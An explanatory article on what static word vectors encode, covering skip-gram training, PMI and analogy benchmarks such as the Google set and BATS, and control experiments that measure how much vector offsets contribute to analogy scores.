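# What word vectors encode: analogies, vector offsets, and the gap between categories and attributes

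## How word vectors are made, and what it means to say they encode something

A word embedding, or static word vector, is a fixed list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. A training program computes these numbers from a large body of text, without a dictionary or human labels. The best-known tool for this is word2vec, a 2013 software package from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, one of word2vec's two algorithms. It also described the kind of result that made the vectors famous, in which subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*.

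Language models have since displaced static vectors in most applications. A language model computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, whereas a static vector stays the same, so the rodent and the computer device share one vector for *mouse*. Static vectors remain useful to researchers because they are simple enough to analyse. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) treats word2vec as a minimal setting for studying how a system learns representations from language. The *king* and *queen* result suggests that word vectors preserve relations between words. Whether the vector for *lemon* also encodes that a lemon is a fruit, or that it is yellow, depends partly on what "encodes" means.

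### The distributional hypothesis

Word2vec rests on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so a word's contexts are a guide to its meaning. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth, who noticed that synonyms such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* tend to occur near the same words, such as *eye* and *examined*. The textbook illustrates the hypothesis with *ongchoi*, a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy vegetable, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

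The guess correctly identifies what kind of thing ongchoi is (it is water spinach), but those sentences don't give the plant's height or price. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, draw a similar contrast with countries: methods built on context are good at showing that Italy is more like Spain than like Germany, but it is much less obvious how to use them to find that Italy has 60 million inhabitants.

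### Counts, cosine similarity and PMI

The simplest way to turn the hypothesis into numbers is to count. Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other, say four on either side. A count-based vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, recording how often that word co-occurs with the target. Such vectors have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia for three target words and three context words:

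| | *computer* | *data* | *pie* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *information* | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| *digital* | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| *cherry* | 2 | 8 | 442 |

To compare two rows, one can multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the dot product, and it is large when both rows have large values in the same columns. Frequent words have larger counts throughout, though, which inflates it. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

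$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). It is 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, even though *information* is about twice as frequent as *digital* in these columns, and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

A raw count has another fault. *France* co-occurs with *the* far more often than with *Paris*, and the first fact is worth almost nothing, since nearly every word co-occurs with *the*. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate of co-occurrence with the rate that chance predicts. Mohammad and Hirst, in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness*, define it as

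$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose a text yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. One word is the first member of 1,000 pairs, and another is the second member of 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would occur together in about two pairs by chance. If they occur together in 16, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 8, and the PMI, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 3. If they occur together in two, the PMI is 0. If they never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity, and a common fix is to set all negative values to zero.

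### How skip-gram trains its vectors

Skip-gram replaces counting with a prediction task. Each word gets two vectors, one for its appearances as the centre word and one for its appearances as a context word near some other centre. Both start as random numbers. Training then moves through the text, and Jurafsky and Martin follow it through a recipe that contains the words "tablespoon of apricot jam, a":

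1. The centre word is *apricot*. With a window of two words on each side, its context words are *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*.
2. For each real pair, such as *apricot* and *jam*, the program draws *k* random words from the vocabulary, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. These are the negative words.
3. For every pair, real or random, the program takes the dot product of the centre vector and the context vector and converts it into a probability that the pair is real. A dot product of 0 gives 0.5, a dot product of 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05.
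4. The program shifts all the vectors slightly, so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for *Tolstoy* and *matrix*.

The loss, the quantity that these shifts reduce, is for one real pair

$$L=-\log\sigma(c\cdot w)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-n_i\cdot w),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $w$ is the centre vector of *apricot*, $c$ the context vector of *jam*, and $n_1,\dots,n_k$ the context vectors of the negative words. A dot product of 3 between *apricot* and *jam* adds only 0.05 to the loss, and one of −3 adds 3.05.

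Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced this scheme, called negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They found that 5 to 20 negative words per real pair were useful on small datasets, and that as few as 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones. Training fails without the random words. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out that if the program saw only real pairs, it could reach a perfect score by giving every word the same vector, provided the dot product was large enough (about 40 would do). They also suggest a reason for using two vectors per word. A word seldom appears in its own context, so the probability of *dog* near *dog* should be low. With a single vector per word, the vector's dot product with itself would have to be low, but it can never fall below zero.

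The update in step 4 gives a rough idea of why the method works. Each step adds a little of *jam*'s context vector to *apricot*'s centre vector and subtracts a little of each negative word's context vector, in proportion to how far off the probability was. After many steps, a centre vector is more or less a weighted sum of its neighbours' context vectors, so two words with similar neighbours end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Goldberg and Levy called this reasoning "very hand-wavy", and they answered the question of why the objective yields good word representations with "We don't really know." Later the same year, they partly answered it by proving that skip-gram's training in effect approximates a table of PMI values.

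Some training settings affect what kind of similarity the vectors capture. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* are other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*. With a window of five, they are *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*. A narrow window therefore favours things of the same kind, while a wide one favours things from the same topic. Word2vec also discards most occurrences of very common words before it forms any windows. At the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy note that this makes the windows reach further, and so makes the similarities more topical. Claims about what word vectors encode therefore apply to vectors trained with particular settings.

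Two other kinds of static vector are common in this literature. Count-based vectors are rows of the table of counts or PMI values, which is sometimes compressed into fewer columns. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits vectors to the table of counts so that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of the pair's count. Rare pairs get less weight in the fit.

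### Vector offsets

A vector offset is the difference between two word vectors, entry by entry. Suppose each word vector has only two numbers, and *man* is (2, 1), *woman* is (2, 3), *king* is (6, 1) and *queen* is (6, 3). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 2), and so is the offset from *king* to *queen*. Adding the first offset to *king* therefore gives exactly the vector for *queen*.

Trained vectors never match so neatly, so the standard procedure looks for the nearest word. To complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", this procedure, called 3CosAdd, computes *b* − *a* + *c* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding *a*, *b* and *c*. The skip-gram loss does not directly reward completing analogies. Karkada and colleagues stress that this ability is a by-product of learning which words occur together. That is a large part of why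 it attracted so much attention.

### Taxonomic, attributive and referential properties

An offset relates two words, but much of what people know concerns the properties of a single thing. A taxonomic property is membership of a category, such as a robin being a bird or a sock being clothing. Here, an attributive property is any other property, such as being yellow, large, loud or dangerous, having wings, living in water, or being good for cutting. These include colours, sizes, parts, habits and uses, and there is no reason to expect them all to be expressed in text in the same way. Both labels apply to kinds of thing, and the examples in experiments mostly come from property norms, which are lists of the properties people write down when describing a thing.

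A referential attribute is a recorded fact about a particular entity. Gupta and colleagues took these attributes from FreeBase, a public database of facts, where the entry for Germany included a latitude of 52.52, a fertility rate of 1.39 for 2010 and a founding date in 1871. Referential attributes can also be yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country belongs to the World Bank. Being a country, by contrast, is a taxonomic property of Germany.

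### Three claims behind the word "encode"

The literature says that vectors "encode" all of these things, and it uses the verb for at least three different claims.

Saying that word vectors encode a relation can mean that the relation appears as a constant offset between vectors. Pennington and colleagues use "encode" this way when they write that the vector space should encode the analogy between *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* as the equation *king* − *queen* = *man* − *woman*. In the paper on negative sampling, Mikolov and colleagues likewise describe many regularities as "linear translations". For example, *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* is closer to *Paris* than to any other word. Researchers can test this claim geometrically by scoring analogy questions, or by measuring directly whether the offsets of many pairs that share a relation point the same way.

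A weaker-sounding claim is that a supervised readout, often called a probe, can recover a property from the vectors. A probe is a simple model trained on labelled examples to predict the property while the vectors stay fixed. The usual choice is a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts yes if the total is above zero. On the toy vectors above, weights of 0 and 1 with a constant of −2 give *king* a total of −1 and *queen* a total of +1, so this readout separates the male words from the female ones. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also passes the total through the function σ to get a probability. Linear regression uses the same weighted sum to predict a quantity, such as a latitude, with weights that minimize the total squared error on the training examples.

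High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that the vectors encode an attribute. With 300 numbers per word, a linear classifier can fit any assignment of yes and no to 301 words, unless all their vectors happen to lie in one hyperplane. The better test is accuracy on held-out items, which were not used to train the readout. Gupta and colleagues held out whole countries and cities, so their model had to predict every attribute of a place without training on any facts about it. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, because if 5 things in 100 are yellow, a classifier that always outputs no is right 95% of the time.

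A constant offset and a successful readout do not guarantee each other. For example, we can leave *man* and *woman* where they were, move *king* and *queen* to (6, 5) and (6, 7), and add *prince* at (4, 7) and *princess* at (4, 9). Every offset is still (0, 2), but no straight line now separates the male words from the female ones. Conversely, a readout may correctly pick out yellow things even though there is no offset to test, because *lemon* has no partner word that means a lemon of another colour.

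The third claim is that some system uses the information. A readout cannot establish this, because the experimenter supplied the labels and trained the weights. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models for interpretability gives the example of a language model that reads "This movie was terrible". A linear probe on the model's eighth layer classifies the sentiment as negative with 98% confidence. This shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the model relies on it. To find out, one has to alter that information in the model's internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly. A set of static vectors is a table with no output to change, so the claim about use makes sense only for a larger system that takes the vectors as input, or for a language model with internal vectors of its own.

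## Analogy tests: which relations vector arithmetic can complete

Psychologists described analogies geometrically long before word2vec. In 1973 Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the difference between two points. They modelled questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" as completing a parallelogram (recounted in Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*). Forty years after their proposal, researchers could compute the points from text alone, and a program could score thousands of such questions in one run.

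### The offset method

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) assumed that all pairs of words with a given relation share one vector offset. They scaled every word vector to length 1 and used the 3CosAdd rule to answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" The rule picks the word whose vector is nearest by cosine to *b* − *a* + *c*, excluding *a*, *b* and *c* themselves.

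Here is a made-up example in which each vector has three numbers and already has length 1:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| *France* | (1, 0, 0) |
| *Paris* | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| *Italy* | (0, 1, 0) |
| *Rome* | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| *Milan* | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |

For "*France* is to *Paris* as *Italy* is to what?", *Paris* − *France* + *Italy* is (−0.2, 1, 0.6). No word has exactly that vector, so the answer is the word with the highest cosine to it. That is *Rome* at 0.98, followed by *Milan* at 0.95 and *Italy* at 0.85. The offset from *France* to *Paris* is (−0.2, 0, 0.6) and the one from *Italy* to *Rome* is (0, −0.2, 0.6). These are not quite parallel (their cosine is 0.9), but the right answer only needs a higher cosine than the other candidates. Excluding the question words from the candidates doesn't change the answer here, but with real vectors it often does, because one of them is frequently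 the nearest word.

### The first scores, from a recurrent network

The vectors in this first test came from recurrent neural networks, not word2vec. These networks are language models that read text one word at a time and predict the next word from a running summary of what they have read. Mikolov and colleagues used networks trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. For comparison, they trained vectors on the same text using latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts.

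Their test set, often called the Microsoft or MSR set, has 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?". To build it, they took 100 of the most frequent words in each of four classes (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base verbs) and matched each word at random with five others from its class. The percentages of correct answers were:

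| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, 320 numbers per word (the best LSA result) | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Recurrent network, 320 numbers | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent networks combined, 1,600 numbers | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Guessing would get a small fraction of 1% right, since the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. At equal size, the network does better mostly on verbs, and the two methods score nearly the same on nouns.

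The same paper also used SemEval-2012 Task 2, a set of 79 finer relations from a competition between language-processing systems. Each relation comes with a few model pairs, such as *clothing* : *shirt*, and a system has to rank further pairs, such as *dish* : *bowl*, by how well they fit the relation. Over the 69 test relations, the network's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. Both scores are low, since a perfect ranking would score 1. The relations include category membership (*flower* : *tulip*) and attributes (*beggar* : *poor*), but the paper gives only the average, so it is unclear how well the vectors did on either.

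The SemEval scores also came from a different formula. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, established this through their own trials and by writing to the researchers. The formula, which they call PairDirection, picks the *d* that maximizes

$$\cos(d-c,\;b-a)$$

PairDirection measures only whether the two offsets point the same way. In Levy and Goldberg's tests with skip-gram vectors, it beat 3CosAdd on SemEval, with 45% accuracy against 38%, but got only 9% on the Microsoft questions, where 3CosAdd got 54%. They attribute the difference to SemEval's candidate pairs, which are already related, so only the direction is left to judge. When the whole vocabulary is available, "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" is likely to bring up words for female things that have nothing to do with royalty. The direction of an offset therefore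 carries some information about the relation, but far too little to find the answer by itself.

People don't follow the parallelogram rule closely either. A 2020 study found that simple similarity heuristics predict the full spread of people's completions better than the parallelogram does. Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate the answers. Five of the models got higher ratings than people did, though by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the models' answers were closer to parallelograms in GloVe's vector space than people's were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people judge to be a good analogy, even if it is a poor account of how they come up with one.

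### The Google analogy set

In the word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues introduced a larger test, now usually called the Google analogy set. It has 19,544 questions of 14 types. Nine types are grammatical (10,675 questions), such as *easy* : *easiest* and *mouse* : *mice*. The other five are semantic (8,869 questions) and cover the capitals of common countries, the capitals of all countries, currencies, the states of American cities, and male–female pairs such as *brother* : *sister*. The researchers listed pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so 68 American cities yielded about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym of the right answer is marked wrong.

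For the comparison, each method was trained on the same 320 million words and represented each word with 640 numbers. One of the methods was word2vec's other algorithm, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

| Vectors | Semantic questions | Grammatical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

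The recurrent network's vectors had completed mainly grammatical relations. Skip-gram's large gain was on the semantic questions, and success on these questions made "*king* − *man* + *woman*" look like evidence about meaning. Trained on 6 billion words, with 1,000 numbers per word, skip-gram answered 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the grammatical ones correctly. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

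The paper also prints some completions from a smaller model, including mistakes. Given *copper* : *Cu*, the model correctly returned *Zn* for zinc and *Au* for gold, but *plutonium* for uranium. Given *Japan* : *sushi*, it returned *bratwurst* for Germany, *tapas* for France and *pizza* for the USA. Most of the wrong answers are the right kind of thing, or at least close to the topic. About 60% of the printed examples would count as correct under the exact-match rule.

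An overall score on the Google set depends heavily on its mix of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, note that the two types about capitals test the same relation and make up 56.7% of the semantic questions. Currencies are much harder. With an improved rule, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors got 78% on the capitals of all countries but only 15% on currencies. No question type pairs a thing with its category or its colour, so a high score on the set is not evidence about either.

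More than half of the questions concern word forms. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) calls such questions trivially easy, since anyone given *try* : *trying* can turn the invented verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what it means. This is a fair criticism of the set as a test of reasoning, but it is less damaging to the claim about vectors, because word2vec never uses a word's spelling. It treats *trying* as an arbitrary symbol, so any link to *try* has to come from the contexts of the two words.

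### Vector arithmetic as a sum of similarities

Levy and Goldberg showed that 3CosAdd can be rewritten without any offset. For vectors of length 1, a cosine is a dot product, and the dot product of *x* with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Finding the nearest word to *b* − *a* + *c* is therefore the same as finding the *x* that maximizes

$$\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,c)$$

The only step left out is dividing by the length of *b* − *a* + *c*, which is the same for every *x* and so can't change which word scores highest. In the toy example, *Rome* gets 0.36 for similarity to *Paris*, 0 for *France* and 0.80 for *Italy*, a total of 1.16. *Milan* gets 0.17, 0 and 0.96, a total of 1.13. *Rome* wins because its greater similarity to *Paris* outweighs *Milan*'s greater similarity to *Italy*.

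The rewritten rule makes some failures easy to understand. For "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", both kinds of vectors that Levy and Goldberg tested gave *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. With count-based vectors, the similarities were:

| Similarity | *Iraq* | *Mosul* |
|---|---|---|
| to *England* (added) | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| to *London* (subtracted) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| to *Baghdad* (added) | 0.206 | 0.244 |
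| Total | 0.217 | 0.244 |

*Iraq* is over one and a half times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, since both are countries. But those numbers are tiny, and the similarity to *Baghdad* swamps them. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying instead of adding, a rule they named 3CosMul:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,c)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Skip-gram vectors can have negative cosines, so their cosines are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying makes the score depend on ratios rather than differences, so the small similarities matter as much as the large one. *Iraq* now scores 0.259 and *Mosul* 0.236.

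They also asked whether neural training creates these regularities. They trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and built count vectors from the same text without a neural network. Each count vector has hundreds of thousands of entries, one for each context word in each position, weighted by PMI with negative values set to zero.

| Rule and vectors | Microsoft set | Google set |
|---|---|---|
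| 3CosAdd, skip-gram | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| 3CosAdd, counts | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| 3CosMul, skip-gram | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 3CosMul, counts | 56.8% | 68.2% |

Skip-gram scores well above the count vectors with the additive rule, but with the multiplicative rule the gap nearly vanishes, and on the Google set it reverses. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the training preserves patterns already present in the table of co-occurrences. This seems right, and it means the patterns have to be explained by the text rather than the neural network. The search rule also matters a lot, since switching from the additive to the multiplicative rule nearly doubled the count vectors' score on the Microsoft set without changing the vectors.

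Each entry in a count vector stands for a known context word, so one can see which contexts two words share. Levy and Goldberg multiplied pairs of vectors entry by entry and listed the largest products. For *woman* and *queen*, these were mostly the names of royal women, such as *Adeliza*. *Berlin* and *Canberra* share *embassy* and *consulate-general*, which occur near capitals. *Sweetest* and *tallest* share possessives that come just before them, such as *world's* and *America's*. The analogies depend on links like these between a word's properties and its neighbours in text.

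Both kinds of vectors also give some wrong answers repeatedly. Skip-gram wrongly returned *Fresno* 82 times for the questions about cities and states, as if it were a typical American place. Levy and Goldberg counted an error as a default if the same wrong word came up at least ten times for one relation, and such errors made up 39% of skip-gram's mistakes.

### BATS, a test balanced by relation

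Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to find out which relations the offset method handles. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into 99,200 questions. The relations fall into four groups of ten: inflection, word formation, dictionary relations (categories, parts, synonyms and opposites) and world knowledge. Where several answers are correct, BATS accepts any of them, so *mammal* and *canine* both count as categories of *dog*.

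The new test was much harder. The researchers trained GloVe on 5 billion words, and its vectors got 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, give averages by group for three kinds of vectors trained on the same text, all with 3CosAdd:

| Group | Example | Compressed counts | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
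| Inflection | *strong* : *stronger* | 44.0% | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Word formation | *life* : *lifeless* | 9.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Dictionary relations | *plum* : *fruit* | 10.1% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| World knowledge | *Athens* : *Greece* | 18.5% | 31.5% | 26.5% |

The three methods score low on largely the same relations. The low scores for word formation surprised Gladkova and colleagues, since these relations are about as regular in spelling as inflections. They suspected that rare words explain some of the failures, but other word-formation relations scored poorly with words of ordinary frequency.

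Some newer vectors are far better at word formation, but dictionary relations remain hard for all of them. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) ran BATS on 13 models, giving the language models single words as input. With 3CosAdd, OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 scored 68% on word formation but only 10% on dictionary relations, compared with 32% and 6% for word2vec. The five open language models tested, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral, did worse than word2vec on both. The search for answers covered only words in WordNet, a lexical database, so these scores are not comparable with those from 2016.

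### Categories and colours by offset

BATS includes both a taxonomic and an attributive relation. A hypernym is a word for a category that contains the thing in question, as *fruit* is for *plum*, and BATS has one set of hypernym pairs for animals and another for miscellaneous things. It also has pairs of things and colours. Gladkova and colleagues chart the scores for single relations for both GloVe and compressed count vectors, and found much the same relations easy or hard for both. They give exact numbers only for the count vectors. With a window of three words, some of these were:

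| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | *Athens* : *Greece* | 77% |
| Country and language | *Bolivia* : *Spanish* | 28% |
| Thing and colour | *blood* : *red* | 18% |
| Person and occupation | *Lincoln* : *president* | 15% |
| Animal and category | *cat* : *feline* | 10% |
| Other thing and category | *plum* : *fruit* | 4% |
| Whole and part | *car* : *engine* | 3% |
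| Animal and shelter | *fox* : *den* | 0% |

Vector offsets complete colour analogies more often than category analogies at every window size from two to eight words. They complete 18 or 19% of colour analogies, between 6 and 11% of those for animal categories, and 4 or 5% of those for other categories. One would conclude from offsets alone that word vectors encode a thing's colour better than its category.

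There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion. Some of the colour score may be luck, since there are only a dozen or so common colour words to choose from. More fundamentally, a constant offset suits relations in which each word has its own partner, as countries and capitals do, but many words share the same category or colour. If *blood* and *cherry* both had exactly the same offset to *red*, they would have to be the same vector. The test also excludes the question words as answers, so it rules out the correct answer, *red*, in "*blood* is to *red* as *cherry* is to what?" A typical error with the count vectors was to answer "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to what?" with *potatoes*.

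Some relations remain difficult even when each relation has its own linear map, which is more flexible than an offset. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and joined the two vectors of each pair end to end. For each relation, they then looked for a matrix that sends related pairs to zero and keeps unrelated pairs away from zero. With GloVe vectors, the average error was 0 for inflection and word formation, 0.47 for world knowledge and 0.92 for dictionary relations.

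The zeros are weak evidence about GloVe. A joined pair has 600 numbers, the word-formation lists have only 101 to 202 pairs, and the researchers measured the error on the same pairs they had used for the fit. Almost any vectors would allow a perfect fit to a one-to-one list of that size. The large errors also result partly from the structure of the lists. Suppose a list contains *apple*–*red*, *apple*–*green* and *blood*–*red*. The joined vector for *blood*–*green* equals *blood*–*red* minus *apple*–*red* plus *apple*–*green*. With any set of vectors, a matrix that sends the three listed pairs to zero must therefore send *blood*–*green* to zero too, although blood is not green. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found higher errors for pairs such as *banana* and *green*, which they attributed to bananas also being yellow.

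A low score with 3CosAdd doesn't show that the vectors lack the information, as Drozd and colleagues demonstrated. They trained a logistic regression to recognize the kind of word the answer should be, such as a capital city, and multiplied its probability for each candidate by the candidate's cosine with the question word. This method, LRCos, learns from nearly 50 example pairs instead of one and uses no offset. On the same skip-gram vectors, it raised the score on inflection from 61% to 87%, on word formation from 11% to 46%, and on world knowledge from 27% to 44%. The score on dictionary relations rose only from 9% to 15%, which Drozd and colleagues suggest is because the answers in relations such as synonymy have nothing in common for a classifier to learn.

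Their error analysis shows how vectors can encode a category that the offset misses. They checked by hand the wrong answers that compressed count vectors gave to questions about people's occupations. 3CosAdd was right 11% of the time and LRCos 52%. The typical 3CosAdd mistake was to return another person with the same occupation. The nearest neighbours of *Bach* are *Haydn* and *Schubert*, so the vector places Bach among composers, but the word *composer* is further away.

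Even where 3CosAdd does well, the offsets may not be constant. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, measured offsets between related words in BATS for 19 sets of published vectors. The mean cosine between offsets was between 0.05 and 0.11, so they were nearly perpendicular on average, whereas the cosine in the toy example was 0.9. That average includes the many relations on which 3CosAdd fails, but it still raises the question of how much of a good score comes from the offset. Researchers have used control experiments on the analogy test to try to measure this.

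### Adding vectors to form phrases

Vector arithmetic can also complete many analogies between phrases. In the paper on negative sampling, Mikolov and colleagues looked for pairs of words that occur together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies. They joined each pair into a single token, so that *Volga River* got its own vector, and repeated the process to get longer phrases. They then wrote 3,218 analogy questions about newspapers, sports teams, airlines and company executives, such as "*Montreal* is to *Montreal Canadiens* as *Toronto* is to what?" (*Toronto Maple Leafs*). Their best skip-gram model, trained on about 33 billion words, got 72% right.

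They also found that simply adding two vectors, with no subtraction and no example pair, often gives a sensible result. These are the nearest tokens to four such sums:

| Sum | Nearest tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| *Czech* + *currency* | *koruna*, *Check crown*, *Polish zolty*, *CTK* |
| *Vietnam* + *capital* | *Hanoi*, *Ho Chi Minh City*, *Viet Nam*, *Vietnamese* |
| *Russian* + *river* | *Moscow*, *Volga River*, *upriver*, *Russia* |
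| *French* + *actress* | *Juliette Binoche*, *Vanessa Paradis*, *Charlotte Gainsbourg*, *Cecile De* |

The researchers' explanation starts from the training objective. Skip-gram learns vectors that predict a word's neighbours, and in its basic form the dot product of a word vector *w* and a context vector *c* is, up to a constant for each word, the logarithm of the probability of finding *c* near *w*. Adding two word vectors adds these logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies probabilities:

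$$c\cdot(w_1+w_2)=\log\big[P(c\mid w_1)\,P(c\mid w_2)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The product works like a logical AND because it is large only when both probabilities are reasonably large. Suppose *Caspian* has a probability of 0.01 near *Russian* and also near *river*, while *Kremlin* has 0.02 near *Russian* and 0.0001 near *river*. The product is 0.0001 for *Caspian* and 0.000002 for *Kremlin*, a 50-fold difference. Adding the probabilities instead would rank *Kremlin* slightly higher. The researchers argue that if *Volga River* often occurs in sentences with both *Russian* and *river*, its vector will be close to the sum of those two words' vectors.

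This argument is informal, and the paper supports it with a few examples rather than a score, but it fits the mistakes as well as the successes. For *Russian* + *river*, *Moscow* ranked above *Volga River*, and Moscow is a Russian city on a river. An AND over contexts picks out words that occur near both *Russian* and *river*, and these need not name rivers in Russia.

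## Control experiments on the analogy test: how much of the score comes from the offset

If 3CosAdd gave right answers only when two pairs of words shared an offset, its score would measure how often they do. But it can also be right when the offsets have nothing in common. Suppose five words have these made-up vectors, all of length 1:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| *cat* | (1, 0, 0) |
| *cats* | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
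| *dog* | (0, 0, 1) |
| *dogs* | (0, −0.28, 0.96) |
| *wolf* | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The offset from *cat* to *cats* is (−0.04, 0.28, 0), and the offset from *dog* to *dogs* is (0, −0.28, −0.04). Their cosine is −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. For "*cat* is to *cats* as *dog* is to what?", 3CosAdd computes *cats* − *cat* + *dog*, which is (−0.04, 0.28, 1). The cosine of this vector is 0.96 with *dog*, 0.85 with *dogs* and 0.75 with *wolf*. 3CosAdd excludes *dog* because it is in the question, so it correctly returns *dogs*.

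The offset here moved the sum away from the correct answer, *dogs*. *Cat* and *cats* are so close together that the offset between them is small, and the sum stays near *dog*. Since *dog* itself is ruled out, the answer is its nearest neighbour, which happens to be its plural. To find out how often this happens with real vectors, researchers have removed or altered parts of the question and checked whether the score changes.

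### Dropping or reversing parts of the question

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google analogy set on skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For a question of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", Linzen compared 3CosAdd with several baselines:

- **c alone:** return the nearest neighbour of *c*, ignoring the example pair.
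- **b and c:** return the word nearest to *b* + *c*, ignoring *a*. For "*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Abuja* is to what?", this looks for a word close to both *Greece* and *Abuja*.
- **Opposite offset:** subtract the offset from *c* instead of adding it.
- **Reversed question:** ask for *c* given its partner, so that *Greece* : *Athens* is the example and *Nigeria* is the word to complete.

None of the rules may return a word from the question. The overall scores for the first two baselines depend on the window size used in training:

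| Window | 3CosAdd | *b* and *c* | *c* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

An offset depends on both *a* and *b*, so a rule that ignores *a* cannot be using one. With a window of five words, such a rule still gets about half of 3CosAdd's score. The vectors with the narrowest window have the lowest score under 3CosAdd but by far the largest lead over the baselines, so they give the best evidence for shared offsets.

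3CosAdd beat the baselines on every relation, but the margin varied widely. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of *c* was the right answer 70% of the time, and reversing the offset still gave the right answer 45% of the time, so success on plurals mainly shows that the vectors for a noun's singular and plural are close together. For superlatives, such as *bad* : *worst*, the baselines did poorly, so the example pair must contribute much more to the score.

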